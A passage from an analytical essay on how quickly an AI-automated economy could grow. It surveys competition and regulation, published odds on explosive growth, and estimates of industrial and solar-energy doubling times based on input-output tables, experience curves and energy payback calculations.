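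Competition might give countries and companies a reason to reinvest. Suppose two countries of equal size could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year by reinvesting everything, but one reinvests only half. Binder calculates that after two years, the country reinvesting everything would produce about twice as much as the other. At the same rates, it would produce about 55 times as much after ten years. The country that consumed more would then depend on its rival's goodwill. Firms competing for a market face similar pressure, so Binder thinks countries and companies would reinvest most of their output even if their citizens and shareholders wanted to spend it.

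Some governments could respond to this pressure more easily than others. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage, and whether such a state could achieve industrial dominance even if it didn't reach AGI first. One plausible advantage is that these governments can hold down consumption without having to win an election afterwards.

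Experience with ordinary growth suggests that the pressure to match other countries' saving can be weak. Erdil and Besiroglu note that East Asian countries have saved as much as 40% of their output, about twice the share they use for Western countries. Several of those countries caught up quickly, but Western voters did not cut their consumption in response. With returns of a few percent a year, a low-saving country falls behind slowly enough to ignore it. But if an automated economy grew at an annual rate of 0.59 times the share of output it reinvested, a country saving 40% would pull ahead of one saving 20% by a factor of ten within twenty years, which would be hard to ignore.

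A country can also be safe without having the largest industry, because nuclear weapons might deter a rival with many times its output, at least until the rival found a defence. The argument that competition drives growth is therefore strongest for the early doublings, when a lead could still be decisive. It would no longer apply if one country won, because a winner with no rivals could consume as much as it liked. The remaining doublings would again depend on what its rulers wanted.

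### Permits and prohibitions

Permit requirements could slow an industrial explosion even if no government decided to stop it. If every power station needs a permit and the number of stations doubles every year, the number of applications doubles too. After ten years, officials would receive about a thousand times as many applications as they do now. They could approve standard designs once instead of examining every site, or let AI check the plans. If they did neither, the speed at which they processed applications would limit growth.

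The time each application takes matters less than the number officials can handle. Firms that expect to grow can apply years in advance, before committing any steel or concrete, so a predictable wait need not slow steady growth. An unpredictable wait is worse because firms cannot plan around it.

Lawmakers could also restrict AI directly. Erdil and Besiroglu list three ways:

- limiting or taxing very large training runs
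- banning AI from certain work without human supervision, as in courts and hospitals
- using copyright to keep developers from training on much of the available data

They doubt that such rules would last for decades across the whole world. Better algorithms and cheaper chips lower the cost of training a system of a given ability, so governments would have to watch ever smaller computing projects. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence needs no more energy than a person uses. Tracking every machine that uses so little energy would take surveillance on an unprecedented scale.

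This reasoning is persuasive for AI software, but much less so for heavy industry. A copy of an AI system fits on a few disks, while a steelworks is visible from orbit and a power station needs roads and transmission lines. Better technology could make factories more compact, but it could not easily hide terawatts of new energy use. So a government that failed to control AI could still limit what AI built.

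A permanent cap on the growth rate would lengthen the ramp-up far more than a temporary ban, which would delay it only for as long as the ban lasted. If governments capped growth in energy use at 10% a year, several times today's rate, thirty doublings would take about 218 years.

Binder also plays down how slowly firms ordinarily adopt new technology. He writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years of adoption is a "rounding error" by comparison. That is fair for predicting a calendar date, but not for measuring the ramp-up from cognitive automation, because a five-year delay would add about a seventh to a 35-year ramp-up.

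### Whether restraint would hold

Binder accepts that regulation would slow the build-out but thinks stopping it altogether would be very hard. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up but China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep robots and AI out of every other country, and the temptation would never go away. Binder concludes that "someone would say yes." In the interview with Moorhouse, he likewise argued that competition makes it hard to sustain a choice to grow slowly.

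One close historical parallel is Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home between the 1780s and the 1840s by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation*, smugglers took out machines and blueprints anyway, workers left, and the government eventually gave up. But Britain was trying to keep a profitable technology to itself, which gave everyone else a reason to get it. A group of countries that held back together would be asking others to accept the same restriction it had accepted, which is easier to negotiate.

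Erdil and Besiroglu think arms control is a better comparison for AI than the regulation of nuclear power, because AI offers such large economic and military gains. They point out that arms control has not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons. But it has had some success. More than eighty years after the first nuclear test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many more could have built them.

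A country that defected would also need time to become dangerous. If it started with 1% of world output and doubled its output every 1.2 years while everyone else stood still, it would match the rest of the world after 6.6 doublings, or about eight years. The first doublings would be slower, which would add several years, particularly if the country started with little heavy industry. It would also have to buy its first robots and chips from abroad, and for now very few countries make the most important parts. Other countries would have about a decade in which they were far stronger and could see the new factories going up. They could cut off supplies, threaten force, or start their own industrial build-up.

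Binder's argument is therefore strongest when the country that allows rapid growth is already large. No coalition could easily cut off the United States or China, and either could match the rest of the world within a few doublings. Restraint would depend mainly on those two governments and on each being able to verify what the other was building.

Their actions in 2026 so far look more like rivalry than restraint. Binder mentions that the American government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release. Those controls and the July import ban on some Chinese robots show that a government can act quickly when it sees a threat. But both measures restrict which country gets the technology, not how much American industry can build. Import bans may even speed up the total build-out by giving each side a reason to build its own robot factories.

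A permanent worldwide stop looks unlikely, though a delay of years looks quite likely. Binder's argument is weakest against an intermediate outcome, in which growth is slow under rules shared by the major powers. Countries would be less tempted to break such rules than to break a ban, because the rules would let all of them get richer.

### Nine objections and their odds

Erdil and Besiroglu went through nine objections to explosive growth (more than 30% a year) and judged how likely each was to prevent it. They use "unlikely" for a probability of 10–33% and "very unlikely" for 1–10%.

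| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation slows AI's economic effects | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs cannot grow fast enough | Unlikely |
| AI automates tasks only slowly | Unlikely |
| AI is too hard to control for wide use | Unlikely |
| Growth does not show up in official statistics | Unlikely |
| Research turns out to be harder than expected | Very unlikely |
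| People prefer goods and services made by people | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| Physical limits stop growth early | Very unlikely |

Each of the nine objections is unlikely to block explosive growth on its own, but if they were independent, the chance that none of them did would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are correlated, which makes it more likely that all of them fail. If AI were very good at solving problems, it would help with most of the obstacles at once. Several of the objections also require a low elasticity of substitution, so they would tend to be right or wrong together. This helps explain why Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at roughly even, and why they consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low if AI can do most or all tasks.

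These odds do not carry over directly to a billion-fold increase in energy use. The objection about official statistics no longer applies, and the preference for human services matters even less than it does for GDP. Physical limits matter far more, because most of the thirty doublings come after the thousand-fold rise that Erdil and Besiroglu think Earth has room for. Regulation is also a bigger obstacle over thirty doublings than over three, since governments would have decades to impose it.

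They are cautious partly because the forecast applies growth models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. The fastest precedent they cite is China, which sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at about 15%. China was catching up, using machines and methods that other countries had already developed, and it still needed decades to build the courts, banks and cities that went with them. A country whose economy grew four or five times as fast would have to rewrite its property law, planning rules and tax system several times within one working life, or have AI do it.

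Binder's growth rates show only what industry could do, as Vasco Grilo complained when he reposted the interview with Moorhouse. Erdil and Besiroglu do give a probability, but they based it on their judgement of each objection, not on a calculation. Neither source gives a probability that people would keep reinvesting half their output for sixty years, which thirty doublings at 2.2 years each would require.

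## How better technology shortens the doubling time

Binder considers a yearly doubling a conservative estimate for an automated economy because it is based on the production methods of 2017, which engineers designed around human workers. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he calculates how much faster industry could grow if it changed its methods but used only technology that exists or once existed.

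### Gains that need no new science

Binder starts from a growth rate of 0.68 a year, or a doubling every 12 months. This rate accounts for construction lags, which he estimates separately for each industry. He assumes that AI removes all waiting for permits and that robot crews match the fastest building times on record. He then makes four changes.

The first change is to remove everything industry buys only because it employs people. A mining company pays for offices, payroll software and its workers' lunches, and robots need none of them. Binder went through the tables row by row, deleting goods that only people use and cutting the cost of trucks and factory buildings by 10%, since they would no longer need cabs or locker rooms. Most of the savings come from offices. This change alone raises growth to 0.88 a year, a doubling every nine and a half months. Binder trusts it more than any of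 the other changes.

Bringing every plant closer to the level of the best adds less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile makes roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. But Binder attributes only about a third of this gap to things AI could fix, such as poor management and outdated software. The rest reflects prices, location and errors in the data. Closing the fixable part of the gap would raise the average plant's output by about 12%. He assumes that half of this gain would come from saving labour, which is worth little once labour is nearly free.

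The third change is to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts thirty years is a sensible purchase when interest rates are around 5%. In an economy that doubles every year, the same machine would still be running after a billion-fold expansion, when it would be a negligible part of the capital stock. It would be better to build a cheaper machine and spend the savings on more factories. The savings are limited, because foundations still have to bear their loads and cables still have to carry their current. On its own, the more ambitious version of this change raises growth from 0.68 to a little under 0.85. Binder doubts that industry could achieve this, because he took the limits for each kind of equipment from the AI model Claude, without measurements to support them.

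Finally, industry could use more labour and less machinery. Robots and computing would cost about 8% of a human worker's wage, so a workshop with many robots and simple tools might be cheaper than a highly mechanised plant. In Binder's central case, half of all industries end up using less than half as much other equipment per unit of output. He warns against taking these results too seriously. Economists have measured how firms respond to small changes in wages, but this calculation assumes that the cost of labour falls by 92%.

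Together, the four changes raise the growth rate to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year, which gives a doubling time of about six months. The full gain is much less certain than the gain from removing offices, because it depends on the changes Binder trusts least.

### Borrowing methods from 1947

American input-output tables go back to 1947, so Binder could also study industry as it was when it used more labour. He found that the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since then. A steelworks that employed fifty people in 1947 might employ five today, but it would need far more machinery per tonne of steel. Replacing workers with machinery made sense while wages were rising, but if labour were nearly free, the old steelworks would be the better investment.

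Seventy years of technological progress lengthened industry's doubling time. Machines improved faster than people did, according to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), but firms gave machines more and more of the work and so needed more machinery for each unit of output. Better technology therefore shortens the doubling time only if it reduces the capital needed for each unit of output.

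An automated economy could not run on 1947 methods alone, because nobody then knew how to make a robot or a microchip. Binder instead imagines five islands, each using the methods of a different year between 1947 and 2017. The 2017 island supplies robots and computing to the others, and all five can trade goods that have changed little, such as aluminium and electricity. A computer program chooses the cheapest source for each of 97 comparable goods. Each island has to use the methods of its own year for everything, so a 1972 aluminium smelter also uses 1972 law firms. The oldest islands make most of the heavy industrial goods, while the 1987 island makes most of the machinery.

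If the islands trade only the goods that Binder can compare most reliably, in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and nobody builds offices, the economy's growth rate is 1.12 a year and it doubles every seven and a half months. If they trade all 97 goods, run their plants better and build cheaper equipment, the growth rate rises to between 1.69 and 1.84 and the doubling time falls below five months. The higher figures are less reliable because they rely on comparing some goods only by inflation-adjusted value. They also assume that industry can keep cutting existing forests. Allowing a year for trees and crops to grow changes some results by as much as 0.45.

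Binder's overall estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. At that pace, thirty doublings would take 10 to 21 years if people reinvested everything. If people instead saved as in the earlier calculation, where growth fell from 0.59 to 0.32, the thirty doublings would take about 16 to 35 years. Binder has not recalculated the slowdown from costlier raw materials for this faster economy, but he thinks it would be small.

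### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Production methods would keep improving during the ramp-up. Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings, and expects their inventions to transform production more than any of the changes above. If new technology shortens every doubling, the whole ramp-up can take surprisingly little time.

Suppose the first doubling takes *d* years and each later one takes a fraction *q* of the time of the one before. Thirty doublings then take

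*d* + *dq* + *dq*² + … + *dq*²⁹ = *d*(1 − *q*³⁰) ÷ (1 − *q*)

If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time, *q* is 0.8 and *q*³⁰ is about 0.001. The total is 0.999 ÷ 0.2, or about five years. The first ten doublings take four and a half years and the other twenty take about six months.

By the end of this sequence, world industry would be doubling in less than 14 hours, which is hard to believe. The formula also implies that any number of further doublings would fit into the same five years. In practice, the doubling time would stop falling at some floor. The table shows how the total time depends on that floor if the first doubling takes one year.

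| Reduction in time with each doubling | No floor | Floor of 1 month | Floor of 3 months | Floor of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 years | 6.2 years | 9.7 years | 16.0 years |
| 10% | 9.6 years | 9.7 years | 11.7 years | 16.7 years |
| 5% | 15.7 years | 15.7 years | 15.7 years | 18.2 years |

A one-month floor on the doubling time makes little difference to the total, but with a six-month floor the total is 16 to 18 years, however fast technology improves at first. These totals leave out the extra time needed at the start to build up the machinery and metals industries.

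### How fast costs fall with experience

A 20% reduction is close to what economy-wide data suggest. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar reason that if robots become twice as easy to make, the robot population can grow twice as fast. They collect estimates of how far production must grow before costs halve, a relationship known as an experience curve. Most of these come from Nagy and colleagues (2013) and Bloom and colleagues (2020).

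If the growth rate doubles after every *n* doublings of production, *q* is 2^(−1/*n*). The last two columns of the table use this formula, with an initial doubling time of one year and no floor.

| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve costs | Reduction in time with each doubling | Time for thirty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | 2–4 years |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | 2–13 years |
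| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | 3–13 years |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% | 3–13 years |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | 3–8 years |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | 5 years |
| Robots | 1 | 50% | 2 years |

Davidson and Hadshar expect one to five doublings to be enough for robots. Their only estimate for robots themselves comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which does not publish its raw data. Computer chip costs have halved after a fifth of a doubling, far faster than anything in the table, but Davidson and Hadshar treat chips as an exception.

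The energy row, whose upper end is 13 years, is more relevant to energy use than the robot row. Old industries may also learn more slowly at first than the table implies. Researchers usually measure an industry's experience by its cumulative production, or everything it has ever made. If steelmakers had already produced thirty times their current yearly output, steel production would have to double more than four times before their cumulative production doubled once. Humanoid robots are so new that their cumulative production can double in months.

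This difference also affects Davidson and Hadshar's result that the number of robots could double in less than a day before the Earth ran out of energy for them. They assume that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 10¹⁴ humanoids, a billion times as many as have been built so far. If costs halved every three doublings, a billion-fold increase would cut the doubling time from a year to a few hours. If costs halved at every doubling, the doubling time would fall below a second, so costs cannot keep falling that fast throughout the increase.

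The same 5% of sunlight is only about 500 times the world's current total energy use. That is nine doublings, enough for costs to halve three times and for the doubling time to fall from a year to about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar themselves mention a similar weakness, which is that factories or infrastructure could hold back everything else if they improve more slowly than robots.

### The case for much faster research

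Experience curves describe how quickly people learned from production, and AI might learn faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

The argument starts from the size of the research workforce. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power available to run AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and efficiency gains let the same computing power run about ten times as many systems of a given ability each year. Together, these make the population of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year. Once AI contributed as much to research as people do, total research effort would start to grow hundreds of times faster than it does now. Better training methods and more capable models could increase the growth further.

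MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest training runs to grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they run into limits on power and other inputs, probably within a decade. Even a few years of such growth would produce far more AI researchers than there are human researchers.

The effect of a century of progress on the doubling time is harder to estimate. At 2% a year, productivity rises about seven-fold in a century. If all that progress went into making machines and buildings cheaper, a doubling time of one year would fall to less than two months. But in the twentieth century, progress mainly saved labour. Researchers in an automated economy would have good reason to focus on saving capital, but nobody knows whether that is as easy as saving labour.

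Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology now doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI algorithms. If the doubling time of industry started at one year and also halved every one to four years, thirty doublings would take between four and a half and ten and a half years. This assumes no help from extra AI research, but it also assumes that factories and power stations improve as fast as robots.

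### What thinking cannot hurry

AI would speed up some kinds of research more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. Industrial engineering needs both reasoning and physical experiments. An AI system might design a new furnace lining in minutes, but the first lining would still have to cure before anyone could heat the furnace.

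Binder's data show how long some of these processes take:

- Precast concrete cures for about two weeks.
- An advanced chip spends about 90 days in the factory.
- Building a large power transformer takes three months, not counting the wait for a place in the queue.
- Building an aircraft's frame takes nine to twelve months, and a ship's hull takes a year.

He assumes that AI could cut most production times to a third, so making a chip would still take about a month. If perfecting a new chip required ten rounds of testing, it would therefore take ten months, however many AI researchers worked on it. The researchers could test thousands of designs in each round and might need fewer rounds, but they could not learn from a chip until the factory finished it.

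Tests of durability take even longer. Engineers can speed up some tests with extra heat or heavier loads, but some faults appear only after a machine has run for years. Cheap, short-lived equipment would shorten testing, because a machine meant to last one year does not need a ten-year test. A rapidly growing economy could also accept more failures, since it would soon replace its equipment anyway. Nuclear plants and dams are exceptions, because a single failure can do enormous damage.

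Fast growth reduces the need to rebuild old factories when technology improves. In an economy that doubles every year, at least half the factories are less than a year old. Firms can put new technology into new factories and leave the old ones alone, because the old ones will soon make up a tiny share of output. But engineers may have to commit to a design before they have learned anything from the previous one. If factories took three months to build and industry doubled every month, industry would be eight times as large by the time the first factory of a new type opened.

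The earlier lag equation implies that cheaper machinery helps less when building is slow. If engineers made all capital a thousand times cheaper, an economy without lags could grow at a rate of 800 per year instead of 0.8, and would double in under eight hours. With a lag of half a year, doubling would take four weeks. To reach doubling times of days, industry would have to build much faster as well as more cheaply.

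### What fast-growing organisms show

Living things are the only machines that already copy themselves without human help. The Max Planck Society's *Cell division at record speed* reports that the fastest known, the marine bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, can double in less than ten minutes, compared with 20 minutes for the common gut bacterium *E. coli*. At ten minutes each, thirty doublings would take five hours.

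Bacteria have less to copy than most organisms, since each is a single cell with a tiny genome. They can also start a new copy of that genome before finishing the last one. According to Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*, *E. coli* needs 40 minutes to copy its genome but divides every 20, because its daughter cells inherit chromosomes that are already partly copied. Industry could likewise start building the next factories before finishing the current ones, so its doubling time can be shorter than the time it takes to build a factory.

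Davidson and Hadshar compare robots to animals with brains, which can at least respond to their surroundings in sophisticated ways. They exclude bacteria because such simple organisms might be unable to build complex machines. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Forethought's podcast on the physical economy also discusses the case for weekly doubling times.

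Davidson and Hadshar call days or weeks an upper bound on how fast robots could double. But an animal that doubles in six weeks shows only that such a speed is possible. Machines might double faster, because evolution had to work with the materials that cells can make and because animals spend much of their effort finding food and avoiding predators. Evolution also does not always favour speed. The conference abstract *On the physiology of Vibrio natriegens and the possible costs of growing* notes that the bacterium does not dominate the marine environments where researchers found it, and examines whether fast growth has drawbacks, such as lower yield or a slower switch between foods.

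Industry could also be slower than rats, because a rat lives on food that other organisms have already made, much like a factory that buys all its parts. The six weeks do not include the time needed to grow the grain. An industrial economy has to mine and refine its own materials, generate its own power and make computer chips, which no animal needs. Plants and algae are a fairer comparison because they build themselves from sunlight, air, water and minerals, though they don't make steel or chips either.

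Biology shows that very complex structures can copy themselves within weeks when they have a supply of suitable materials, but it sets neither a minimum nor a maximum doubling time for an industrial economy. Energy equipment has a separate physical minimum, because a power source must run for some time to produce as much energy as it took to build.

### Smaller machines

Bacteria multiply faster than rats partly because they are smaller. A small object has more surface for its volume, so it can take in material faster relative to its weight. Small machines also have less distance to cover. An arm a fifth as long completes each movement in a fifth of the time if its tip moves at the same speed.

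An engineer who commented on Binder's series used this principle to design a workshop that could reproduce itself. He estimated that a workshop with full-size machines and human staff would also take about a year to double. His estimate fell to about five weeks when he assumed that the workshop ran around the clock, that its equipment wore out sooner and that everything was five times smaller. He noted that some processes, such as heating materials in an oven, do not speed up in this way.

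Machines a fifth of the normal size make parts that weigh 1/125 as much, and equipment such as bulldozers is of little use at that size. The engineer proposed letting the small machines multiply first and building full-size equipment later. This could work if the small machines could make large ones, perhaps by assembling them from many small parts. But a small lathe cannot machine a large turbine shaft in one piece, and small machines cannot easily lift heavy loads.

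### Atomically precise manufacturing

In the last of Davidson and Hadshar's three stages, atomic-scale machines build a very wide range of structures, limited only by physics. Engineers call this atomically precise manufacturing, or molecular nanotechnology. The machines might copy themselves and then, on instructions from AI, build larger and more complex machines. Davidson and Hadshar also think AI might develop this technology quickly, before robot factories had multiplied much.

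The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, and the chemist Richard Smalley became its best-known critic. Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, objected that a mechanical arm could not control a chemical reaction. He argued that the arm would need many fingers to hold all the atoms involved, and there would be no room for them. The atoms would also stick to the fingers, so the arm could not release them.

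Drexler replied that his machines would not need such fingers. Living cells already use a molecular machine, the ribosome, to assemble proteins one molecular unit at a time. Smalley answered that this kind of chemistry depends on water and cannot make steel or computer chips. Cells show that molecular machines can build complicated things, but not that they can build the equipment of an industrial economy. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose molecular factory that could settle the question.

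The length of the ramp-up depends less on this dispute than on how quickly ordinary machines could double. Suppose the first doubling takes one year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. If industry could never double faster than rats do, all thirty doublings would take 6.8 years. Nanotechnology with no speed limit would cut that to five years. But if ordinary machines could never double in less than six months, the total would be 16 years, and nanotechnology could shorten that by up to eleven years.

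## The energy needed to build energy supply

A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it must run to produce as much energy as it took to make. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder gives the example of a panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to build from raw materials and produces 10 MJ a day, which gives a payback time of ten days.

The payback time limits how fast an economy can grow if all its energy comes from such panels. Suppose people used every joule from the panels to make more panels. Each day the panels would produce a tenth of the energy that went into them, so their number could grow by at most a tenth a day. In general,

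maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

The shortest possible doubling time is therefore 0.69 times the payback time, or about a week in this example, even with free robots and unlimited raw materials.

### Payback times today

Silicon solar panels now take about a year, depending on location, to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and they last about 20 years, according to the *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute. Panels in sunnier places recover that energy much sooner. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reported the institute's figures for one typical Chinese-made rooftop system, which would need 0.44 years in India and 1.42 years in Canada.

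Payback times have fallen mainly because manufacturers use less silicon. An earlier edition of Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* gives about 16 grams per watt of capacity in 2004 and 2 grams in 2024. Vernon, in *The Marginal Energy Source's Past*, thinks the amount could easily halve again, but he expects items such as aluminium frames to become the largest use of energy, so thinner silicon would save less and less.

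Vernon also cites a study in which modern panels return nearly thirty times the energy used to make them. That ratio matters in a slow-growing economy, which has decades to collect the energy. In an economy that doubles every year, it matters much more how soon a panel returns the energy used to make it.

Most published payback times depend on an accounting convention. pv Europe's *Fraunhofer ISE PV Report* explains that researchers convert a panel's electricity into the primary energy the grid would use to supply the same amount. If power stations turn 40% of their fuel into electricity, each unit of solar electricity counts as 2.5 units. The convention makes sense where solar power replaces fuel. But in an economy that runs entirely on solar power, gas furnaces would have to run on electricity instead. A published payback time of one year would stay at one year if panel makers already used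 only electricity, and would rise to 2.5 years if they used only heat from fuel.

Binder's figure for an all-electric economy falls within this range. He took the American input-output tables, replaced fossil fuels with electricity throughout, and supplied the electricity from today's large solar farms. The payback time came to about 1.6 years, so energy supply could double no faster than every 13 months.

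### Why energy is the tightest sector

Industry needs other products besides energy to make more energy, so Binder calculated a payback time for each industry, which is the time its equipment takes to produce enough output to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. The table assumes robots do all the work, plants run around the clock with realistic downtime, and nobody builds offices.

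| Industry | Payback time with the energy mix of 2017 | Payback time in an all-electric economy on today's solar |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| **Maximum growth rate of the whole economy** | **1.15 a year** | **0.48 a year** |

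The whole economy grows more slowly than any one industry's payback time would allow, because each industry also has to supply all the others. The economy could double every seven months with the 2017 energy mix, or every 17 months with today's solar panels. Thirty doublings would then take 18 or 43 years respectively, without allowing for construction lags or consumption. The growth rates in earlier sections assume the 2017 energy mix, so they are too high for an economy that relies on today's panels.

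Free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth. Binder gives no equivalent figure for the all-electric economy. But if that economy differs only in its energy supply, free energy should also raise its growth rate to about 1.5, more than tripling it. An economy that has given up fossil fuels would therefore gain much more from cheap energy than one that still uses them.

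### The minimum energy for making materials

Engineers could shorten the payback time by using less material or spending less energy on each kilogram, but thermodynamics limits the savings per kilogram. Iron ore, for example, is mostly iron combined with oxygen, and separating the two takes a minimum amount of energy regardless of the furnace's design. Chemists can calculate this minimum, the Gibbs free energy of synthesis, from standard tables.

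Binder compared the minimum with actual energy use for 123 materials. For most, the minimum is between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. The table gives the values for four materials in his design.

| Material | Energy used today (MJ per kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |

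The first column overstates the room for improvement, because it counts the fuel that power stations burn to generate the electricity. The world's best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. Getting closer to the minimum usually requires extra heat-recovery equipment, which takes energy to build.

To produce a tonne of copper, miners dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock, and the crushing takes far more energy than the chemistry. Unusually, the chemistry alone could in principle yield energy, because copper's usual ore contains sulphur, and turning the sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more energy than freeing the copper takes.

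Even if industry reached the minimum for every material, the payback time of Binder's whole system would fall only by a factor of three or four. Most of his savings come from using much less material.

### A solar power system built to last a year

Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for decades. Following his earlier argument for cheap, short-lived equipment, Binder designed every part of his system to last one year and to be as light as its function allows.

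The panel is a plastic film that robots would roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre. It contains two layers of perovskite, a class of crystals that absorb light strongly. Each layer is half a micrometre thick. The upper one captures visible light, and the lower one captures the near-infrared light that passes through. The perovskite layers take little energy to make. About half of the energy needed to make the panel goes into the plastic, and much of the rest goes into thin coatings of aluminium oxide that keep water out.

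A square metre of film takes 4.08 MJ to make. At a sunny site, it would deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night, assuming 25% efficiency and some losses from dust and heat. At 40 joules a second, it would take about 28 hours to produce the energy needed to make the film alone.

The rest of the system takes more energy to build. Copper cables carry the current up to 50 metres to a converter, which raises the voltage for long-distance transmission. Engineers would now use silicon carbide switches in such a converter, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for a rapidly doubling industry. Binder therefore uses ordinary silicon, even though this makes the converter's iron core 2.7 times as heavy. Bare aluminium lines on steel towers then carry the power at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential.

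Binder chose iron-air batteries to supply power at night. They charge by turning iron ore into metallic iron and discharge by letting the iron react with oxygen from the air. A battery can store only as much energy as its chemical bonds can hold, and making those bonds usually takes a comparable amount of energy, so he wanted a storage material that takes almost no energy to produce. Iron ore suits this because it needs little processing. Iron-air batteries lose 45% of the energy put into them, compared with 10–15% for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material per megajoule stored.

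The table adds up the energy needed to build the system for each watt of average power it delivers.

| Transmission distance | Panel (MJ per watt) | Cables, converters and lines (MJ per watt) | Storage (MJ per watt) | Payback time | Payback time at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 km | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 4.8 days | 1.4 days |
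| 1,000 km | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 0.20 | 2.06 | 0.19 | 28.4 days | 9.9 days |

At 1,000 km, the total is 0.90 MJ per watt. One watt is one joule per second, so the system takes 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days, to produce as much energy as it took to build. Cables, converters and lines account for nearly two-thirds of the total.

Batteries take energy to build, but they can save even more energy by reducing the amount of conductor that transmission lines need. Without batteries, a line has to carry the noon peak and stands idle at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor for the same average power. If factories stood next to the panels, the energy payback time would be 1.7 days without batteries, with the factories running only in daylight, and 4.3 days with batteries. If the factories were 1,000 km away, it would be 12.3 days without batteries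 and 10.4 days with them.

### Adding the factories

The 10.4 days include the energy for making and installing the system but not the energy for building the factories that make it. As with the earlier estimates of robot prices, rapid growth makes the energy used to build factories matter much more, because most factories are new and have produced very little.

Binder measures the energy needed to build a plant by its breakeven time, which is how long the plant must run before as much energy has gone through it as went into building it. His aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build. It produces about 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes about 62 terajoules, so it breaks even after 16 days.

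If an economy grows at a rate of g per day, the average age of its equipment is 1/g days. At a growth rate of 0.05 a day, for example, the average smelting cell has been running for 20 days. Building it then adds 16/20, or 80%, to the energy cost of its aluminium. More generally, each step in making the solar system adds its own direct payback time, multiplied by 1 + g × its breakeven time. Adding up 36 processes gives

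payback time = 10.4 + 154g

where 154 is the sum of each step's direct payback time multiplied by its breakeven time, in days squared. The largest contributions are:

| Process | Direct payback (days) | Breakeven time (days) | Contribution to the 154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting | 2.97 | 16 | 46 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 29 |
| Making silicon switches | 0.12 | 151 | 17 |
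| Copper smelting and refining | 0.38 | 21 | 8 |
| All other steps | 6.56 | – | 54 |

Aluminium and towers make up almost half of the total, so moving factories closer to the panels would save energy on factories as well as on power lines.

The fastest possible growth rate is 1 divided by the payback time, and the payback time itself depends on growth. Multiplying the two gives

154g² + 10.4g = 1

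The positive solution is g = 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year. At that rate, the full payback time is 18.7 days, including 8.3 days for the factories, and energy supply doubles every 13 days. If building the factories took no energy, supply would double every week.

### What delays do to the result

Materials also take time to process before the system produces any power, but most steps take only hours. Refining copper takes about a week, because a stronger current would make the metal grow in branching spikes, but the system contains little copper. Waiting for daylight is a more common delay, since a solar field that robots finish at dusk produces no power until morning.

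Factories take longer, with Binder estimating two to three weeks for most of them, including the time to make their materials. Aluminium cells and porcelain kilns could take up to five weeks because their linings would crack if heated too quickly. When he applies the earlier lag equation to all these delays, the doubling time rises from 13 days to 16.

| Design | Doubling time without delays | Doubling time with delays |
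|---|---|---|
| 0 km, no storage | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| 0 km, with storage | 7.3 days | 10 days |
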